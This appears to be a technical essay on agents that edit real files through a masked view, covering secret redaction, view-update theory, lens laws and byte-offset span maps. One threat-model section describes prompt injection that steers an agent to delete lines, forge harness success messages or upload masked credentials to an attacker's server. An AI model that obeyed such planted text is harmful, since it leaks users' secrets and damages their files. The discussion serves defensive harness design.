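# Agents that edit real files through a redacted or transformed view

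## Why an agent may have to edit a file it has not fully seen

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to do things such as read a file, run a command or replace some text. A program around the model, called the harness, carries out the model's requests and returns the results as text for it to read. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes this cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt, and the model replies with either a message for the user or a tool call, such as a request to run `cat README.md`. To handle that request, the harness runs the command, appends the file's text to the prompt and queries the model again. Edits also go through a program outside the model. With Anthropic's text editor tool for Claude models, the model specifies a file, an old string and a new string. The developer's application then opens the file,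 makes the replacement and returns a short report such as "Successfully replaced text at exactly one location."

The model has access to a file only through the text the harness gives it, and that text may differ from what is on disk. The source is the real file, byte for byte, and the view is the altered copy the agent gets. Some alterations are harmless. In Anthropic's example, the harness puts a number in front of every line, and anyone can remove the numbers to recover the source. Other alterations permanently remove information, and hidden content is anything in the source that nobody could recover from the view alone.

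Secrecy is the most obvious reason to hide part of a file from an agent. The model usually runs on its provider's servers, so a file that the agent reads leaves the user's machine. Codex, for example, resends earlier messages and tool results with each request, so a password in one tool result goes out with every later request until the harness condenses the conversation. A harness can prevent this by masking the password first. According to *Secrets & Network*, Cursor's documentation for its cloud coding agents, the product replaces the values of "runtime secrets" with [REDACTED] in tool results, chat transcripts and commits.

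File length is probably a more common reason. Every model has a context window, a limit on how many tokens (roughly, word fragments) it can handle in one call. Anthropic's tool reference for Claude Code, its coding agent, lists a default limit of 25,000 tokens per read. An agent that asks for a whole file above that limit gets the first page and a "PARTIAL view" notice. If the file is above 256 KB, the agent gets an error with an instruction to read a portion instead. Claude Code does not count a partial read as having read the file, but it lets newer Claude models edit a file they have never read, as long as reading it would not have required the user's permission. It is therefore normal for an agent to edit a file without having seen all of it, even when the file contains no secrets.

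Some file formats also have to be converted before a model can read them. Claude Code renders ranges of PDF pages as images, shrinks large pictures and presents a Jupyter notebook as a series of cells. It refuses spreadsheets and zip archives and points the agent to a script that can read the format, so the agent sees only what the script extracts. Writing changes back can also lose information. When the agent replaces a code cell in a notebook, the tool clears that cell's saved outputs. When the agent deletes a text file in an old encoding and recreates it, the new file is in UTF-8.

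### An example file

Take a configuration file of three lines:

```
API_KEY=s3cr3t
DB_PASS=hunter2
PORT=8080
```

The harness masks the two credentials, so the agent's view is:

```
API_KEY=[HIDDEN]
DB_PASS=[HIDDEN]
PORT=8080
```

The user asks the agent to change the port to 9090. The agent can see the port, so it has all the information it needs. But it edits the view it was shown, and the program that will use the file reads the original.

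Two functions, get and put, connect the source and the view. Get computes the view from the source, here by replacing each secret value with the placeholder [HIDDEN]. Put, also called write-back, carries the edit back to the source. Get produces the same view whether the API key is `abc` or a string of forty characters, so put cannot recover the source from the edited view alone. It therefore takes both the edited view and the old source, and returns a new source. In the example, it should return the two credentials unchanged, followed by `PORT=9090`. The old source can stay on the machine where the harness runs, and the model never needs to receive it.

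A user can avoid the problem by barring the agent from the file altogether. In Claude Code, a rule that denies reading a path also blocks editing it, because the editing tools change content that the model has to be able to read back. This is safe, but here it stops the agent from changing a public number because the number sits below two private ones. A more thorough remedy is to keep credentials out of such files. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) argues that nobody should trust a model to enforce secrecy, and that reusable credentials belong outside both what the model reads and the running environment that the agent can inspect. The paper reports a test of one commercial vault in which the agent completed an authenticated call without ever holding a key. But many projects already have files like the one above, and tools such as *airgap* show an agent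 a redacted version of them while saving its edits to the real ones.

### Four requirements

**The edit lands where the agent meant it to.** Masking can prevent this because it moves the text. Counting characters from zero, the digits 8080 begin at position 39 in the view but at position 36 in the source, since [HIDDEN] is two characters longer than `s3cr3t` and one longer than `hunter2`. If the agent tells the harness to "replace four characters from position 39 with 9090", and the harness applies that instruction unchanged to the source, the replacement starts at the final zero of the port and produces `PORT=8089090`. An instruction to replace line 3 would have worked, because this mask neither adds nor removes lines, but a mask that folded a long private key into one line would also change the numbers of the lines after it.

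**Hidden content survives.** An edit should not change anything hidden by accident, though `hunter2` should disappear if the user asks for a new database password. If an agent changes the port by returning the whole file, and the harness saves that text as it stands, the port will be right but the literal word [HIDDEN] will replace both the key and the password. In *Cursor Cloud is redacting environment variable values found in code*, a user of Cursor's cloud agents reported this problem.

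**No secret reaches someone who isn't allowed to read it.** Who is allowed depends on the secret. The file's owner may read `hunter2`, but the model's provider and visitors to a public code repository may not. Suppose `put` updates the port correctly and the harness then reports the change as a diff, which usually includes three unchanged lines on either side of a change. The file has only two lines above the port, so the diff shows both credentials in full, and the harness appends it to the next prompt. Masking what the model reads therefore does little good unless the harness also masks its replies to writes.

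An agent needs to be told truthfully what happened to its edit, because it plans its next step from that report. Suppose its view ends with the lines `DB_PASS=[HIDDEN]` and `PORT=8080`, and it asks to replace both together to be sure of hitting the right place. A harness that searches the source for that text will report no match, because the source has the real password where the view has `[HIDDEN]`. The report is correct about the source but baffling to an agent that has just read those lines. The agent may conclude that somebody else changed the file, or give up on small edits and rewrite the whole file, which can lose the credentials. A similar problem has occurred without any secrets involved. Until version 2.1.208, Claude Code's search tool returned "No files found" when the search program had rejected the pattern as invalid, even if the text was there.

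The last two requirements are compatible as long as a truthful report of a change does not have to be complete. The fullest report would be the new file itself, which would expose the hidden values. A report such as "PORT is now 9090; the two hidden values are unchanged" is true and gives the agent the information it needs without revealing those values.

### Whom the design has to distrust

How hard these requirements are to meet depends on what the designer assumes about the other parties. Designers commonly make one of three assumptions, and a defence built for one can be nearly useless under another.

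The mildest threat is a provider that *SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) calls "honest-but-curious", meaning one that runs the model correctly but may keep whatever it receives. By default, OpenAI keeps logs that may include prompts and responses for up to 30 days, or longer where the law requires, although it can exempt customers it approves. Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets a default minimum of 30 days for its most capable models, including Claude Fable 5.2, with a temporary exemption for some eligible customers. There is less evidence that providers read or use what they keep. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* states that by default no employee can read the retained conversations, and that any human review is recorded in a log that the reviewer cannot alter. OpenAI does not train on API data unless the customer opts in. Still, the owner of a key loses control of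 it when it stays in someone else's logs for a month. The company that makes the harness may also keep a copy. Cursor, for example, stores the conversation history of its cloud agents indefinitely unless the customer deletes it or sets a limit.

A provider of this kind threatens only the third requirement, because it passes the agent's edits along unaltered. Masking addresses that threat but puts the other requirements at risk. Without masking, the view of the example file would be identical to the source, and write-back would just mean saving the file.

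Masking file reads also covers only part of what the provider receives. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 17,022 skills (add-on packages that extend what an agent can do) from a public marketplace. Debug logging accounted for 73.5% of the vulnerabilities found, because agent frameworks feed whatever a program prints into the model's context. In the example, a start-up script that prints its settings would expose the masked values even if the agent never opened the file.

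A second assumption is that the agent means well and makes mistakes. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models on real documents from 52 professional fields. The models were asked to make a substantial edit and then reverse it, repeating this until each document had gone through 20 edits. A perfect editor would have ended with the original document. On the study's similarity scores, the three best models fell about 25% short of that, and the average shortfall across all 19 was 50%. The errors were sparse, severe and silent. Giving four of the models tools for reading files, writing files and running code made the results worse by 6 points on average, though the paper describes the harness as basic.

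The percentages are out of date, since the newest of those models date from early 2026 and stronger ones have replaced them. The tasks were also much more demanding than changing a port (one was splitting a ledger into separate files by category and merging it again), and 17 of the 19 models handled Python files without loss. But these models could see the whole document. An agent working from a view can make all the same errors, and can also make errors about text it cannot check.

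A fallible agent threatens the first two requirements most directly, because it may pick the wrong line or rewrite a file it should have patched. It can also break the third by accident. For example, if it copies the API_KEY line into a README and put restores placeholders wherever they appear, the README will contain the real key. The harness is responsible for the fourth requirement, which matters more when the agent errs often, since an accurate report is the agent's main chance to notice its mistakes.

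The most pessimistic assumption is that an attacker is controlling the agent. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in text the agent will read, such as a web page, a bug report or a comment in a downloaded package, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) reports on a survey by OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security. Coding agents make up 28 of the 53 agent projects OWASP tracks and account for most of its new data on attacks.

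Models have become much harder to fool with prompt injection. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* gives Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 5: no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios and, in a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, a 2.0% success rate after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for the previous model. A 2% risk is small for a single user, but an attacker who plants text in a popular package can try it on everyone who installs it. CyberScoop reported that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre thinks it very possible that prompt injection will never be fully fixed.

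An agent under an attacker's control puts all four requirements at risk. The attacker can choose where it edits and can have it delete the DB_PASS line. The planted text can also imitate the harness's messages, so that the agent believes a write succeeded when none took place. Secrecy is the most exposed, because masking controls only what the model reads, and the model can move a secret without reading it. A UT Austin lecture on protecting secrets notes that a plaintext secret in the workspace is available to every tool call the agent may make, and so to any malicious instruction that steers one. On the example file, a command that uploads the configuration to the attacker's server would send `s3cr3t` and `hunter2` while the agent's own view still showed [HIDDEN]. Xia and Park say that their system does not stop this kind of theft. AWS's *Use secrets safely with AI Coding Agents* describes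 a safeguard in which a wrapper script fills in secrets so that the agent need not fetch them. It calls this a best-effort defence, not a security boundary, and tells customers to restrict the agent's permissions and network access as well.

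## The view-update problem and the laws of a sound write-back

Database researchers were already working on write-back in the 1970s. A relational database stores data in tables, and a view is a saved query whose result users can open as if it were another table. An administrator might define one so that payroll staff see only the columns they need. The database can show a view by simply running the query, but writing through the view is harder. When a user changes a row of the result, the database has to find a change to the stored tables that would make the query produce the edited result. Researchers call this the view-update problem. Dayal and Bernstein (1978), in *On the Updatability of Relational Views*, warned that an update which makes sense to the user of a view may not translate correctly into an update of the database.

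The masked configuration file has the same structure as a database view. The stored tables correspond to the source, the query corresponds to get, and the database needs a put.

### Edits with no translation, or several

The two tables below resemble a running example in Bancilhon and Spyratos's *Update Semantics of Relational Views* (1981). Each employee belongs to one department, and each department has one manager.

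```
Staff                      Managers
Employee   Department      Department   Manager
Ana        Sales           Sales        Wu
Ben        Sales           Support      Diaz
Cy         Support
```

A join pairs up rows from two tables that agree on a shared column, here the department. A view that joins these tables contains:

```
Employee   Department   Manager
Ana        Sales        Wu
Ben        Sales        Wu
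Cy         Support      Diaz
```

Suppose a user changes the manager in Ana's row to Diaz and leaves Ben's row alone. The Managers table can hold only one manager for Sales, so both Sales rows must show the same manager, and no contents of the two tables would produce the edited view.

Now suppose the user deletes Cy's row instead. The system could remove Cy from Staff, remove Support from Managers so that Cy's row has nothing to pair with, or do both. All three produce the same view, but the database may lose an employee, its record of who runs Support, or both. *Relational Lenses* (Bohannon, Pierce and Vaughan, 2006) shows that this ambiguity arises even when each table has a single row. For Ana's row, only removing Ana from Staff does exactly what the user asked, because removing Sales from Managers would also take Ben's row out of the view.

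Both difficulties arise in the three-line file. Changing the port to 9090 has many translations, because any pair of credentials would produce the same edited view. When the agent replaces `DB_PASS=[HIDDEN]` with `DB_PASS=swordfish`, no file produces the edited view, because `get` would mask `swordfish` too. Strictly speaking, an agent cannot set a new password through this view, although a user might well ask it to.

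SQL, the standard language for relational databases, deals with ambiguity mainly by limiting which views users can update. The conditions listed in Micro Focus' *Inserting, Updating, and Deleting Values in Views* require a change to one row of the view to correspond to a change to one row of a single table, which excludes joins. Later versions of the standard allow more, according to Foster's *Bidirectional Programming Languages* (2010). For other views, the major database products let a programmer attach a trigger, which is code that runs whenever someone tries to change the view. A trigger can carry out any policy, but the programmer has to check by hand that it agrees with the query that defines the view, and keep the two consistent whenever the tables change. A developer who writes a mask and its write-back code separately has the same burden.

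SQL also has a clause for one kind of edit that has no translation:

```
CREATE VIEW SalesStaff AS
  SELECT * FROM Staff WHERE Department = 'Sales'
  WITH CHECK OPTION
```

Without the last line, a user could open SalesStaff and change Ben's department to Support. The database would make the change in Staff, and Ben's row would disappear from the view because it no longer met the view's condition. WITH CHECK OPTION makes the database reject any new or changed row that would fall outside the view, so Staff stays unchanged and the user gets an error.

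### Three laws for get and put

Programming-language researchers approached the problem from the other side. Instead of starting from a query and looking for a way to reverse it, Foster, Greenwald and colleagues (2007), in *Combinators for Bi-Directional Tree Transformations*, designed a language in which every program defines a get and a put together. They call the pair a lens. It has to obey two laws, GetPut and PutGet, and may also obey PutPut. The equations are older than the name: Johnson, Rosebrugh and Wood (2011), in *Lenses, fibrations and universal translations*, trace them to work by F. Oles on models of computer storage in the early 1980s. With s for a source and v for a view, the laws are:

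```
GetPut:   put(get(s), s) = s
PutGet:   get(put(v, s)) = v
PutPut:   put(v2, put(v1, s)) = put(v2, s)
```

**GetPut** means that saving an unedited view leaves the source unchanged. A put that saves the view's text as the new file breaks this law, because even an unedited save overwrites the credentials with `[HIDDEN]`, which is the damage the Cursor user reported. The same put obeys PutGet, however, because the mask leaves `API_KEY=[HIDDEN]` unchanged. An agent that checks its work by rereading the file therefore sees what it wrote, and the check doesn't reveal that the credentials are gone.

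Bancilhon and Spyratos set a similar condition, calling a translation "acceptable" if it leaves the database unchanged whenever the view does not change. Their example of an unacceptable one is an update to a table of managers that also hires an extra employee in every department, which the table would not show. GetPut can be too strict for real files, because a converter may change spacing that nobody cares about. Foster's quotient lenses relax it for differences that the programmer declares inessential.

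**PutGet** means that reading the file after a write shows exactly the edited view. The simplest put that breaks it discards the edit and returns the old source, which still obeys GetPut because it never changes anything. The misplaced edit that produced `PORT=8089090` breaks PutGet too, and rereading the file would reveal the mistake.

No put can satisfy PutGet for the edit `DB_PASS=swordfish`, because no source has that view. A harness could reject the edit, much as WITH CHECK OPTION would. It could also save the new password and show [HIDDEN] on the next read, which is what most users would want, but the designer ought to state this exception to the law. A weaker law has precedents. Foster describes document editors by Mu, Hu and Takeichi in which one view may contain two lists of names that must match. When a user adds a name to one list, the editor adds it to the other, so the view after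 the write contains more than the user typed.

**PutPut** means that after two consecutive writes, only the second counts. A put can obey GetPut and PutGet but break this law. For example, a put might return the old source if the view is unedited, and otherwise save the edited view with `changeme` in place of both credentials. It obeys GetPut because an unedited view causes no change, and PutGet because the mask hides `changeme` as it hides any other value. But if the agent changes the port to 9090 and then back to 8080, the file ends up with two useless credentials, whereas a single write of the original view would have left it intact.

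This put is artificial, but Foster proves that any get capable of producing every permitted view has a lawful put of this kind. Such a put keeps the old source when the view is unchanged and otherwise returns an arbitrary source with the right view. The two basic laws, GetPut and PutGet, therefore do not protect hidden content once the agent makes any edit.

Adding PutPut closes much of that gap. Suppose the agent writes some view v1 and then writes the original view, get(s), again. By PutPut the outcome is the same as if it had written only the original view, and by GetPut that outcome is s:

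```
put(get(s), put(v1, s)) = put(get(s), s) = s
```

Any edit can therefore be undone through the view, and undoing it also restores the hidden values. After the first write, the file must still contain enough information to recover `s3cr3t` and `hunter2`, because put has no other source for them.

### Holding the hidden part constant

Bancilhon and Spyratos found a way to construct such a put in 1981. They add a second view, called a complement, which contains at least whatever the user's view leaves out, so that the two views together determine the source. For the example file, the pair (`s3cr3t`, `hunter2`) is a complement of the masked text.

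To translate an edit, put computes the complement of the old source s and looks for a source with that complement and the edited view v. At most one exists. If g computes the complement, put(v, s) is the source s′ for which get(s′) = v and g(s′) = g(s). On the example file, put combines the text containing `PORT=9090` with the two old credentials, which gives the file the user wanted. If no such source exists, the edit is untranslatable and put rejects it.

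This method protects hidden content because no edit can alter the complement or anything that can be worked out from it alone, such as the length of the password. If the complement is the credentials themselves, an agent can change the port however it likes and leave every character of the credentials unchanged.

The size of the complement affects which edits are possible. The whole source is always a valid complement, but holding it constant would forbid every edit. Bancilhon and Spyratos prove that shrinking a complement never forbids a permitted edit or changes its translation, and it may permit others. If the complement of the example file also included the file's length, the agent could change 8080 to 9090 but not to 443. A designer therefore wants a minimal complement, meaning one with nothing superfluous in it. Only a view that shows everything or nothing has a unique minimal complement,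 so there is usually more than one to choose from.

They also prove a converse. Suppose any combination of permitted edits is also permitted, and the user can always reverse an edit through the view. Then every translator that meets their conditions holds some complement constant, whether or not its designer thought of it that way. Johnson and colleagues describe the corresponding result for lenses, that a get and put obeying all three laws amount to a constant-complement translator.

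Much here depends on the requirement that users can reverse every edit, which Keller (1987) objected to in *Comment on Bancilhon and Spyratos' "Update semantics and relational views"*. He showed that without this requirement, at least one quite reasonable translator preserves no complement. His objection has some force for files, because people do delete things for good. A user who asks an agent to remove an obsolete password may not want the system to keep enough information to restore it.

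Bancilhon and Spyratos left open how to compute any of this. Franconi and Guagliardo (2012), in *On the Translatability of View Updates*, gave a general method for checking whether an edit has a unique translation under a constant complement, for views and updates that can be expressed in first-order logic. A harness that masks known fields in a configuration file doesn't need such a general method, because it can keep a list of the values it removed and put them back.

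### Why PutPut is often too strict

PutPut causes trouble when the user deletes something. Foster and colleagues give the example of an address book with a phone number and a web address for each person, and a view that shows only the phone numbers. The user changes Pat's number, removes Chris and adds Jo. Put writes Pat's new number beside Pat's old web address, drops Chris's entry, and gives Jo a default web address because it has no other. If the user then adds Chris back with the same number, PutPut would require Chris's real web address to return, but the first write deleted it, so Chris gets the default too.

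The same thing happens if the agent deletes the line `DB_PASS=[HIDDEN]`, saves the file, and then adds the line back. An ordinary put removes `hunter2` with the line, so when the placeholder returns, there is no copy of the password to restore.

A designer who insists on PutPut has to either reject such deletions or keep the deleted values somewhere in the source. Foster calls requiring PutPut of every lens "a draconian condition" because it would exclude many transformations that programmers need. He calls only the lenses that obey PutPut "very well behaved" and requires just GetPut and PutGet of the rest.

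This choice reflects a preference for totality, the requirement that put accept every view in its declared set. If put can refuse edits, users face constraints they cannot see and discover each one only when a save fails. Foster's lenses were developed in a project to synchronise calendars, bookmarks and address books, sometimes with nobody present to handle an error. A lens could avoid a difficult edit only by excluding the edited view from the set in advance. For some views, though, put cannot both accept every edit and preserve everything hidden, and Foster gives up preservation.

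When an agent is working on credentials, there is a stronger case for rejecting an edit that would destroy a hidden value, unless the user has clearly asked for it. The agent can read the error message and try something else, which takes one more model call, whereas a lost password may exist nowhere else. Foster, Pierce and Zdancewic later developed secure lenses, which add guarantees about the confidentiality and integrity of data.

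Some violations of PutPut are harmless. Foster and colleagues describe a lens whose source contains a text and a hidden version number, and whose put raises the number by one whenever the text changes. Two successive changes raise it by two, while writing only the final text would raise it by one. This violates PutPut, but it is how a version counter is supposed to work. A designer therefore has to consider what the hidden content is for before treating a violation as a fault.

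### Which translation is the correct one?

Other researchers tried to define a correct translation by comparing the possible changes to the database. As Bancilhon and Spyratos report, Dayal and Bernstein's 1978 rule was that a view update is translatable if exactly one database update produces it and meets certain further conditions. Dayal and Bernstein admitted that they were uncomfortable with uniqueness as a criterion but had found nothing better. Their difficulty was that a view's definition often does not contain enough information to show what a change to the view should mean. Bancilhon and Spyratos agreed, and proposed the complement as the missing information.

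A uniqueness rule is safe because the system never has to guess. But if every database update that produces the right view counts as a candidate, the rule rejects the port edit, because that edit is compatible with any pair of credentials. The rule becomes useful only when further conditions exclude candidates that change credentials for no reason.

Keller, in *Choosing a View Update Translator by Dialog at View Definition Time* (1986), used five criteria for judging how a view update is translated into database changes. A translation should have no side effects on the database, change no row more than once, and make no unnecessary changes. It should not replace a row where a simpler replacement would do, and it should not delete one row and insert another in the same table. If each line of a configuration file counts as a row, these criteria exclude a port edit that also alters the API key,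 and they discourage rewriting a whole file to change one line.

The lens laws contain nothing comparable, and Foster explains why. A lens receives the whole edited view but no record of the steps that produced it. It therefore works with any editor, but it has no way to compare the sizes of two changes. GetPut covers only the extreme case in which the view has not changed.

Even Keller's criteria often leave several candidates. A view might show the members of a company's baseball team by selecting the employees whose records have a team flag. When somebody deletes a row from it, the database could delete the employee's record or just clear the flag. Clearing the flag is presumably right for a baseball team, but in a view of the company's New York managers, a deletion might well mean that the person has left the company. Keller gives a similar pair of cases and concludes that the structure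 of a view doesn't determine which change is right. His solution is to have a program question the database administrator when the view is defined. It asks, for example, whether users may delete rows at all and whether a deletion should remove the record or alter it. The answers determine the translator, and ordinary users never see the questions.

Bohannon and colleagues put the policy into the program instead. Their relational lenses are a query language in which each expression defines both a view and its update policy. The operators are those of relational databases, with annotations that specify how changes to the view are written back. A programmer can state, for example, that deleting a row from a join removes the person from Staff and leaves Managers unchanged. A type system then checks the laws and totality by tracking functional dependencies (rules such as "each department has one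 manager") and conditions on rows.

Both approaches settle the policy before any editing begins. For a harness, the mask's design would specify what happens when the agent deletes a masked line. Otherwise, the write-back code has to guess each time or ask the agent, which has less information about the hidden content than the harness does.

### The cost of finding a clean deletion

Finding a suitable translation can also take a lot of computation. In *On Propagation of Deletions and Annotations Through Views*, Buneman, Khanna and Tan (2002) asked whether some set of deletions from the stored tables removes a given row from a view and leaves the view's other rows in place. For some simple kinds of query this question is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm answers it in a reasonable time for every large database.

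One of their examples has one table of users and their groups and another of groups and the files they can open. The view shows which users can open which files but leaves out the groups. Suppose Ana can open a report through twenty groups and an administrator deletes the row for Ana and the report. For each group, the database must remove either Ana from the group or the group's access to the report. That gives 2^20 combinations, or about a million.

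Many combinations would also remove access that should stay. If Ben can open the report only through groups 2, 4 and 5, the report has to stay in at least one of them. If Ana needs a budget file that only groups 1, 2 and 3 can open, she has to stay in at least one of those. There are three ways to satisfy each condition, but a choice that satisfies one may violate another. Buneman and colleagues show that, even with only two tables of two columns each, conditions like these can encode a version of 3SAT, a standard NP-hard problem about making a list of logical conditions true together.

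Combining joins with unions, which merge the results of several queries, makes the problem NP-hard as well. For both combinations, it is also NP-hard to find the smallest set of stored rows whose removal deletes the chosen row, even if damage to other rows of the view does not matter. Without joins, when a query only selects rows, drops columns and merges results, a deletion without side effects always exists and the database can find it quickly. The problem is also manageable for queries that only select and join, and for those that join and drop columns when the joins follow keys, the columns that identify each row. Buneman and colleagues say that most joins in practice follow keys.

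A masked configuration file is one of the easy cases, because each line of the view comes from one line of the source. The hard cases could arise if a harness built its view by combining files, for example to list every service that can use a given credential, and then let the agent delete entries from the list.

### Lawful puts that disagree

Even all three laws together do not determine put from get, because one get can belong to many lawful puts. The laws do determine get from put, however, because get(s) is the only view that put can write into s without changing s. GetPut guarantees that put(get(s), s) = s. If any view v satisfies put(v, s) = s, then PutGet gives v = get(put(v, s)) = get(s).

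Bancilhon and Spyratos illustrate this with a table of products, in which the view shows only each product's cost. The hidden columns contain the sale price, the profit and the profit rate, which is profit divided by cost. A user lowers the cost by 10 percent. For a product that costs 100 and sells for 150, there are three natural complements, with these results:

| Held constant | New cost | Sale price | Profit | Profit rate |
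|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sale price | 90 | 150 | 60 | 66.7% |
| Profit | 90 | 140 | 50 | 55.6% |
| Profit rate | 90 | 135 | 45 | 50% |

Every row of the table comes from a put that obeys GetPut, PutGet and PutPut. Whether customers should benefit from the lower cost is a business decision that can't be derived from the view or the laws.

The configuration file also has strange puts that obey every law, though it seems to leave less room for disagreement. One such put swaps the API key and the database password whenever the port changes from even to odd, and swaps them back when it becomes even again. Saving an unedited view changes nothing, the next read shows exactly the edit, and only the last of several writes counts. The put even holds a complement constant: the two credentials, taken in the file's order when the port is even and in reverse order when it is odd. Yet moving the service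 from port 8080 to 9091 would stop it from logging in to anything. Keller's ban on side effects would exclude this put, since it alters two lines that the edit left alone. Rereading the file through the mask would not expose the swap, because the view is the same with the credentials in either order. A test of write-back code therefore has to compare the hidden values in the source before and after an edit.

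## Finding the place in the real file that an edit refers to

The lens laws assume that `put` receives the whole edited view. Most agents send something smaller, such as an instruction to replace one line or one phrase, so the harness has to work out which bytes of the source the agent means. It can do this with a span map, a table that pairs each stretch of the view with the stretch of the source it came from.

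### Building the span map

The harness can build the map while it computes the view, since it has the position of each placeholder and the length of each hidden value. The map for the example file is below. Positions count bytes from zero, every line ends with a one-byte newline, and ranges exclude their end position, so 8–16 covers bytes 8 to 15.

| View | Source | Text in the view | Text in the source | Shift |
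|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–8 | 0–8 | `API_KEY=` | the same | 0 |
| 8–16 | 8–14 | `[HIDDEN]` | `s3cr3t` | |
| 16–25 | 14–23 | newline, `DB_PASS=` | the same | 2 |
| 25–33 | 23–30 | `[HIDDEN]` | `hunter2` | |
| 33–44 | 30–41 | newline, `PORT=8080`, newline | the same | 3 |

The shift is a piece of text's position in the view minus its position in the source. It rises by 2 after the first placeholder and by another 1 after the second. A forty-character key would make it negative, because the placeholder would be shorter than the key.

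The port value is at 39–43 in the view and at 36–40 in the source. Writing `9090` at the view's offsets, which produced `PORT=8089090` earlier, also deletes the final newline, byte 40 of the source. Bytes 41 and 42 don't exist, so a strict program would report an error, but many programming languages silently shorten such a range to fit the file. If the file had a fourth line, `HOST=db1`, those bytes would exist, so even a strict program would report no error, and the result would be `PORT=8089090ST=db1`.

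To translate an edit that replaces bytes a to b of the view, the harness can follow these steps:

1. Find the rows of the map that the range touches.
2. If the range lies within one row of copied text, subtract that row's shift from a and b, and make the replacement there in the source.
3. If the range touches a placeholder, reject the edit or hand it to a separate rule for hidden values.
4. Rebuild the map, because the edit may have moved everything after it.

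For the port, 39 − 3 = 36 and 43 − 3 = 40. For any position in copied text, the calculation is:

```
source position = view position − sum of (placeholder length − hidden length)
```

The sum runs over the placeholders before that position.

Pi, an open-source coding agent, already uses a similar mechanism. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven agent systems, describes how Pi standardises quotation marks, Unicode variants and trailing spaces before it looks for the text an agent wants to replace. Pi makes the replacement in the standardised copy, then applies the result to the original bytes line by line, so that untouched lines keep their exact spacing. Pi does this to tolerate small typing differences, but the same approach would protect a hidden value on a line that the agent didn't change.

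### Edits at a boundary, across one, and in a row

Suppose the agent wants to add a line `REGION=eu` after the API key, and inserts a newline and that text at position 16 of the view. Position 16 is both the end of the first placeholder and the start of the copied text after it. If the harness matches the end of the placeholder to the end of the hidden value, both rows of the map give position 14 in the source, just after `s3cr3t`. If it instead counts the placeholder's eight bytes from the start of the hidden value, it gets position 16 in the source, between the D and the B of `DB_PASS`.

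An insertion can also do damage when it lands in the right place. If the agent inserts `prod-` at position 8, directly before the placeholder, the source becomes `API_KEY=prod-s3cr3t`. The old key is still there in full, but the new value doesn't work. The mask then hides the whole new value, so the next read shows `API_KEY=[HIDDEN]` without the prefix. This breaks PutGet, and the harness can catch it by computing the view of the new source before saving and comparing it with the view the agent asked for.

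Boundaries are harder to map back to the source when the mask leaves no placeholder. If the mask removed the whole `DB_PASS` line, an insertion at the start of the `PORT` line could go before the hidden line (source position 15) or after it (source position 31), and both would give the same view. With a placeholder line, these two places have different positions in the view, 17 and 34.

Agents often quote more text than they change. For example, an agent might replace view bytes 17–43, which hold the last two lines, with the same two lines and a new port. The algorithm above would reject this edit because the range crosses a placeholder. A harness can avoid this by first removing the text that the old and new versions share at the beginning and end. The remaining edit replaces `808` with `909` at view bytes 39–42, which translate to source bytes 36–39 and include no hidden text.

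This trimming doesn't help when an edit starts inside the placeholder, for instance at position 29, between the two Ds of `[HIDDEN]`. That position doesn't correspond to any point in `hunter2`, so the harness has to refuse the edit. If the edit deletes the whole password line, the range 17–34 maps exactly to 15–31, but the deletion destroys a hidden value, and whether to allow that is a policy decision.

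Two edits in a row can go wrong even if each is correct alone. Suppose the agent works out two edits from the original view and sends them together. One inserts `REGION=eu` and a newline at position 17, and the other replaces 39–43 with `9090`. The harness translates them to source positions 15 and 36–40 and applies them in that order. The insertion shifts everything after it by ten bytes, so 36–40 now holds the last four characters of the password. The port stays at 8080 and the password becomes `hun9090`, which the mask hides.

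Applying the edits from the end of the file to the beginning avoids this, because no edit then moves text that a later edit refers to. If the agent rereads the file between the two edits, it will give the port's position as 49–53, and the harness will need a new map. The harness therefore has to know which version of the view each edit refers to.

### What "position 40" counts

Programs can disagree about positions even when nothing is hidden. Put a comment line at the top of the real file:

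```
# café 🚀
API_KEY=s3cr3t
DB_PASS=hunter2
PORT=8080
```

Unicode gives each character a number called a code point, and an encoding stores that number as one or more code units. The documentation of *lsp-positions*, a library for locating text in source code, explains that a character takes one to four bytes in UTF-8 and one or two units of two bytes each in UTF-16. The é here is one code point, one UTF-16 unit and two bytes in UTF-8. The rocket is one code point, two UTF-16 units and four bytes. "Position 40" therefore has three meanings:

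| Unit | Length of the comment line with its newline | What is at position 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Code points | 9 | the P of `PORT` |
| UTF-16 units | 10 | the newline before `PORT` |
| UTF-8 bytes | 13 | the e of `hunter2` |

Python counts code points in a string, JavaScript counts UTF-16 units, and Go and Rust count UTF-8 bytes. If one part of a harness finds a position and another part, written in a different language, uses it, the edit can land in the wrong place, for example in a password instead of a port number.

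The Language Server Protocol, which code editors use to communicate with programs that analyse code, defines a position as a line number and an offset within that line, both counted from zero. According to the documentation of LSProtocol, a library for the protocol, offsets count UTF-16 units by default, and every server must support that. Since version 3.17, the editor and the server can instead agree on UTF-8 or UTF-32 when they connect. UTF-32 units are the same as code points.

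Because the offset restarts on every line, an emoji affects only the offsets of the text after it on the same line. The port value is at line 3, offset 5, in all three encodings. The units still matter on lines with non-ASCII characters. A bug report on Go's *x/tools/internal/lsp* describes how the language server mixed up UTF-8 and UTF-16, so a jump to a definition landed in the wrong place and completing the Cyrillic letter п inserted half of it.

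Agents' tools add another mismatch, because they usually number lines from one. mcpls_core's *encoding.rs*, part of a bridge between agents and language servers, converts between the two numberings as well as between encodings. Files from Windows often end each line with two characters, a carriage return and a newline, and a position in the protocol can't fall between them, according to the comments in Go's *lsppos* (2021). If the view shows only the newline, it hides one byte at each line ending. In the original three-line file, the port would then be two bytes later in the source, and the span map would have to count those bytes too.

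### A private key folded into one line

Line numbers in the view match the real file under the example mask, but they can stop matching if a mask removes lines. For example, one redaction pattern in lean_ctx, a tool that gives agents compressed views of files, reduces a whole private key to a single line. The tool's editing code, *ctx_edit.rs*, applies this pattern to the diffs it reports.

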